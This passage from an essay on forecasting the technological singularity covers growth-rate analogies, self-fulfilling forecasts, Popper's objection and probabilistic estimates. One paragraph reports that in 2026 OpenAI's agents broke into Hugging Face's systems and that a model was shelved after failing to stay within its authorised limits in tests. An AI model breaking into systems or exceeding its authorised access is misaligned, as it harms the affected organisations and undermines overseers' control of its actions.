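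| Electricity | US factories took nearly forty years after the first power stations to get half their power from electric motors | Slow effects on the economy, even if the technology is ready |
| The Industrial Revolution | Economic growth became many times faster | Growth could speed up again |
| The origin of humans | A species somewhat better at solving problems and cooperating came to dominate the others | A modest lead in ability could bring enormous power |

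The economist Robin Hanson has made a forecast from the third comparison. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people hunted, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years or so in the industrial age. The doubling time fell by a factor of 250 in the first transition and 60 in the second. Another jump of similar size would cut it to between three weeks and three months. But this forecast rests on two transitions, and someone who counts electricity or computers as comparable events can object that neither caused such a jump.

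The length of the record matters as much as the type of event. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten wrote that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but much faster than that over a longer period. He also wrote that population growth had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 69,000, 6,900, 690 and 70 years. Christiano asked whether there was room to reach 10 percent or even 100 percent. Population growth never reached those rates, but whether output growth could is still an open question.

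Some of this disagreement disappears once forecasters say what they are forecasting. The history of chips is a reasonable guide to how quickly hardware improves, and the history of electricity is a better guide to how quickly companies reorganise around a new technology. Both could apply to AI. It is hard to predict whether AI will do research itself or only assist with it. If it does research itself, electricity is a poor comparison, because AI could help design its successors and electric motors could not.

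### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a published forecast about technology may cause its own success or failure, because people respond to it. The chip industry's road map is a familiar example of a forecast that helped cause its own success. Fisher and Severini see the same risk in AI, where companies and states that believe human-level AI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it first. They argue that if it does become inevitable, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

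The problem doesn't always make accurate forecasts impossible. Suppose forecasters publish a year *f* for human-level AI, and people's reactions cause it to arrive in year *g*(*f*). A forecast of 2030 starts a race, and the AI arrives in 2036. A forecast of 2050 leaves everyone relaxed, and it arrives in 2046. If reactions vary evenly between these cases, then

*g*(*f*) = 2036 + 0.5 × (*f* − 2030)

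Both forecasts are wrong, but a forecast of 2042 comes true, because *g*(2042) is 2042. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast and the possible outcomes stay within fixed limits.

Political reactions are often abrupt. Suppose governments would halt AI development if a published forecast put human-level AI before 2040, delaying it until 2050, and would otherwise do nothing, so that it arrived in 2034. Then no published date could come true. In practice, forecasters also don't know how people will react, and they can't learn this from a chart of past progress. MacIntyre thought this ignorance was unavoidable because people can't predict decisions they have not yet made. He denied that anyone can predict social events in the way they might predict physical ones, according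 to *Alasdair MacIntyre* (2021), a blog post about his 1972 lecture on the subject.

Decisions that nobody could have predicted from a capability trend affected AI development in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. After another incident on 20 September, it paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

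OpenAI was responding to incidents, so these decisions are better evidence that choices matter than that forecasts change them. Their effect on a long forecast depends on how long they last. At the 131-day doubling time that METR measured from 2023, a two-week halt to all progress would leave the time horizon only about 7 percent below the trend, too little to detect. A one-year halt would leave it at about a seventh of the forecast level. Shelving a model can make the public trend appear to slow even when the more capable model already exists, because METR plots models by release date.

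The evidence from the autumn doesn't show a general slowdown. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, yet METR found in November that the company's models were still improving faster than before on well-defined tasks. METR's assessment did not measure the effect of OpenAI's pauses.

### Inevitable or probable

Fisher and Severini think disputes about AI's future depend less on technical facts than on views of history. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and distinguish strong and weak forms of each position.

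Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable. In 1983 Vinge wrote that he was more certain the singularity would come than how it would, and that the technical route was "not important". The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the weak transformationalist position in 2009. He thought a posthuman future likely if current trends continued and superintelligence was feasible, but did not claim either was certain. Weak skeptics such as Modis also make long-range forecasts, but use different curves. Strong skeptics doubt that such forecasts are worth making. For example, the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

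According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a position has to answer three questions, none of which is open to scientific proof:

- Can people build non-biological intelligence, and could they recognise it?
- How long a period should forecasters use when they make predictions about technology?
- Will technology grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate?

They describe the third question as a race between bottlenecks and innovations. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, but if innovations do, each one makes the next easier and progress keeps accelerating.

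Their claim about proof is right, but evidence can still make some answers more plausible than others. Researchers can test how quickly errors grow as forecasts look further ahead, which bears on the second question. They can also measure how much harder research becomes as a technology improves, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips, and whether AI speeds that research up. Neither measurement settles what will happen in 2045, but both are evidence a forecaster should consider, whatever their philosophy of history.

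Popper's argument defeats the claim that the singularity must happen, because nobody can guarantee discoveries not yet made. It is much less effective against the claim that the singularity has, say, a 20 percent chance of happening by 2045. A Mises Wire essay on Popper mentions a similar defence of Marx, that he described tendencies and not inevitable outcomes.

However, Fisher and Severini warn that probabilities can hide strong assumptions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on expert surveys instead. In the most recent of those surveys, 31 percent of the people contacted replied, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. People who already took human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to answer. This possible bias is a good reason to distrust the survey's exact percentages,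 but it doesn't show where the respondents got their opinions.

### The charge of faith

Other critics think belief in the singularity isn't based on evidence. In 2012 the logician Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compared it to belief in miracles, since both concern momentous events that nobody has seen and that are distant in time. They argued that a rational person needs either a sound deductive argument or strong empirical evidence for such an event, and that singularitarians had neither. They concluded that believers are fideists, whether or not the singularity eventually happens. Fideism is the view that faith is in some sense independent of reason, or even opposed to it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

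The charge fits some of Kurzweil's language. Fisher and Severini quote him calling the singularity humanity's "destiny" and describing the spread of order through the universe as the purpose of technological change, claims that no measurement of chips could support.

The charge of faith doesn't fit the forecast as a whole. A commenter in the forum thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross* noticed that Bringsjord and his co-authors set out to debunk arguments for the singularity, which is odd if its believers rely on faith. Kurzweil published data and dates, and people have shown that some of them were wrong. A person can have bad reasons for a belief without holding it on faith. The demand for near-certainty is also too strict, since few plans about the future would meet it. Vinge answered that planners should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true.

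### Why people forecast anyway

People can't avoid acting on some view of the future. A government that approves a power station with a forty-year life has to assume something about the 2060s. If it refuses to consider large changes from AI, its plans usually rest on a forecast that the world will stay much the same.

Decisions often don't require predicting a date. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion if AI advanced very rapidly. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of that loss is above 2 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can therefore agree to buy it.

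Sceptics can use probabilities as well. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that ruling out a technology requires showing that every possible way of building it will fail, including ways nobody has imagined. It arrives at its own estimate of 0.4 percent by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions. One condition, given a 70 percent chance, is that regulation does not derail development, so a forecast can allow for political choices even though a fitted curve does not. But errors compound when many estimates are multiplied. Raising the probability of each of ten conditions from 60 to 80 percent raises the total from 0.6 to 11 percent.

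A wide range of dates answers some objections better than Kurzweil's single year. It can allow for pauses and for a necessary discovery taking decades. It can also combine several reference classes, though the evidence doesn't determine how much weight each should get. Suppose that comparing AI with electricity gives a 1 percent chance of explosive economic growth by 2045, and comparing it with the Industrial Revolution gives 30 percent. A forecaster who puts 90 percent of the weight on electricity gets about 4 percent overall, while one who weights the two equally gets about 16 percent. Both would buy the safeguard above, but only the second would buy one that requires a chance above 10 percent to be worthwhile.

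Popper's objection to predicting the content of discoveries still holds, and so does Vinge's doubt that anyone can predict what superhuman minds would do. A forecaster can assign some probability to outcomes nobody has thought of, but still won't know how to prepare for them.
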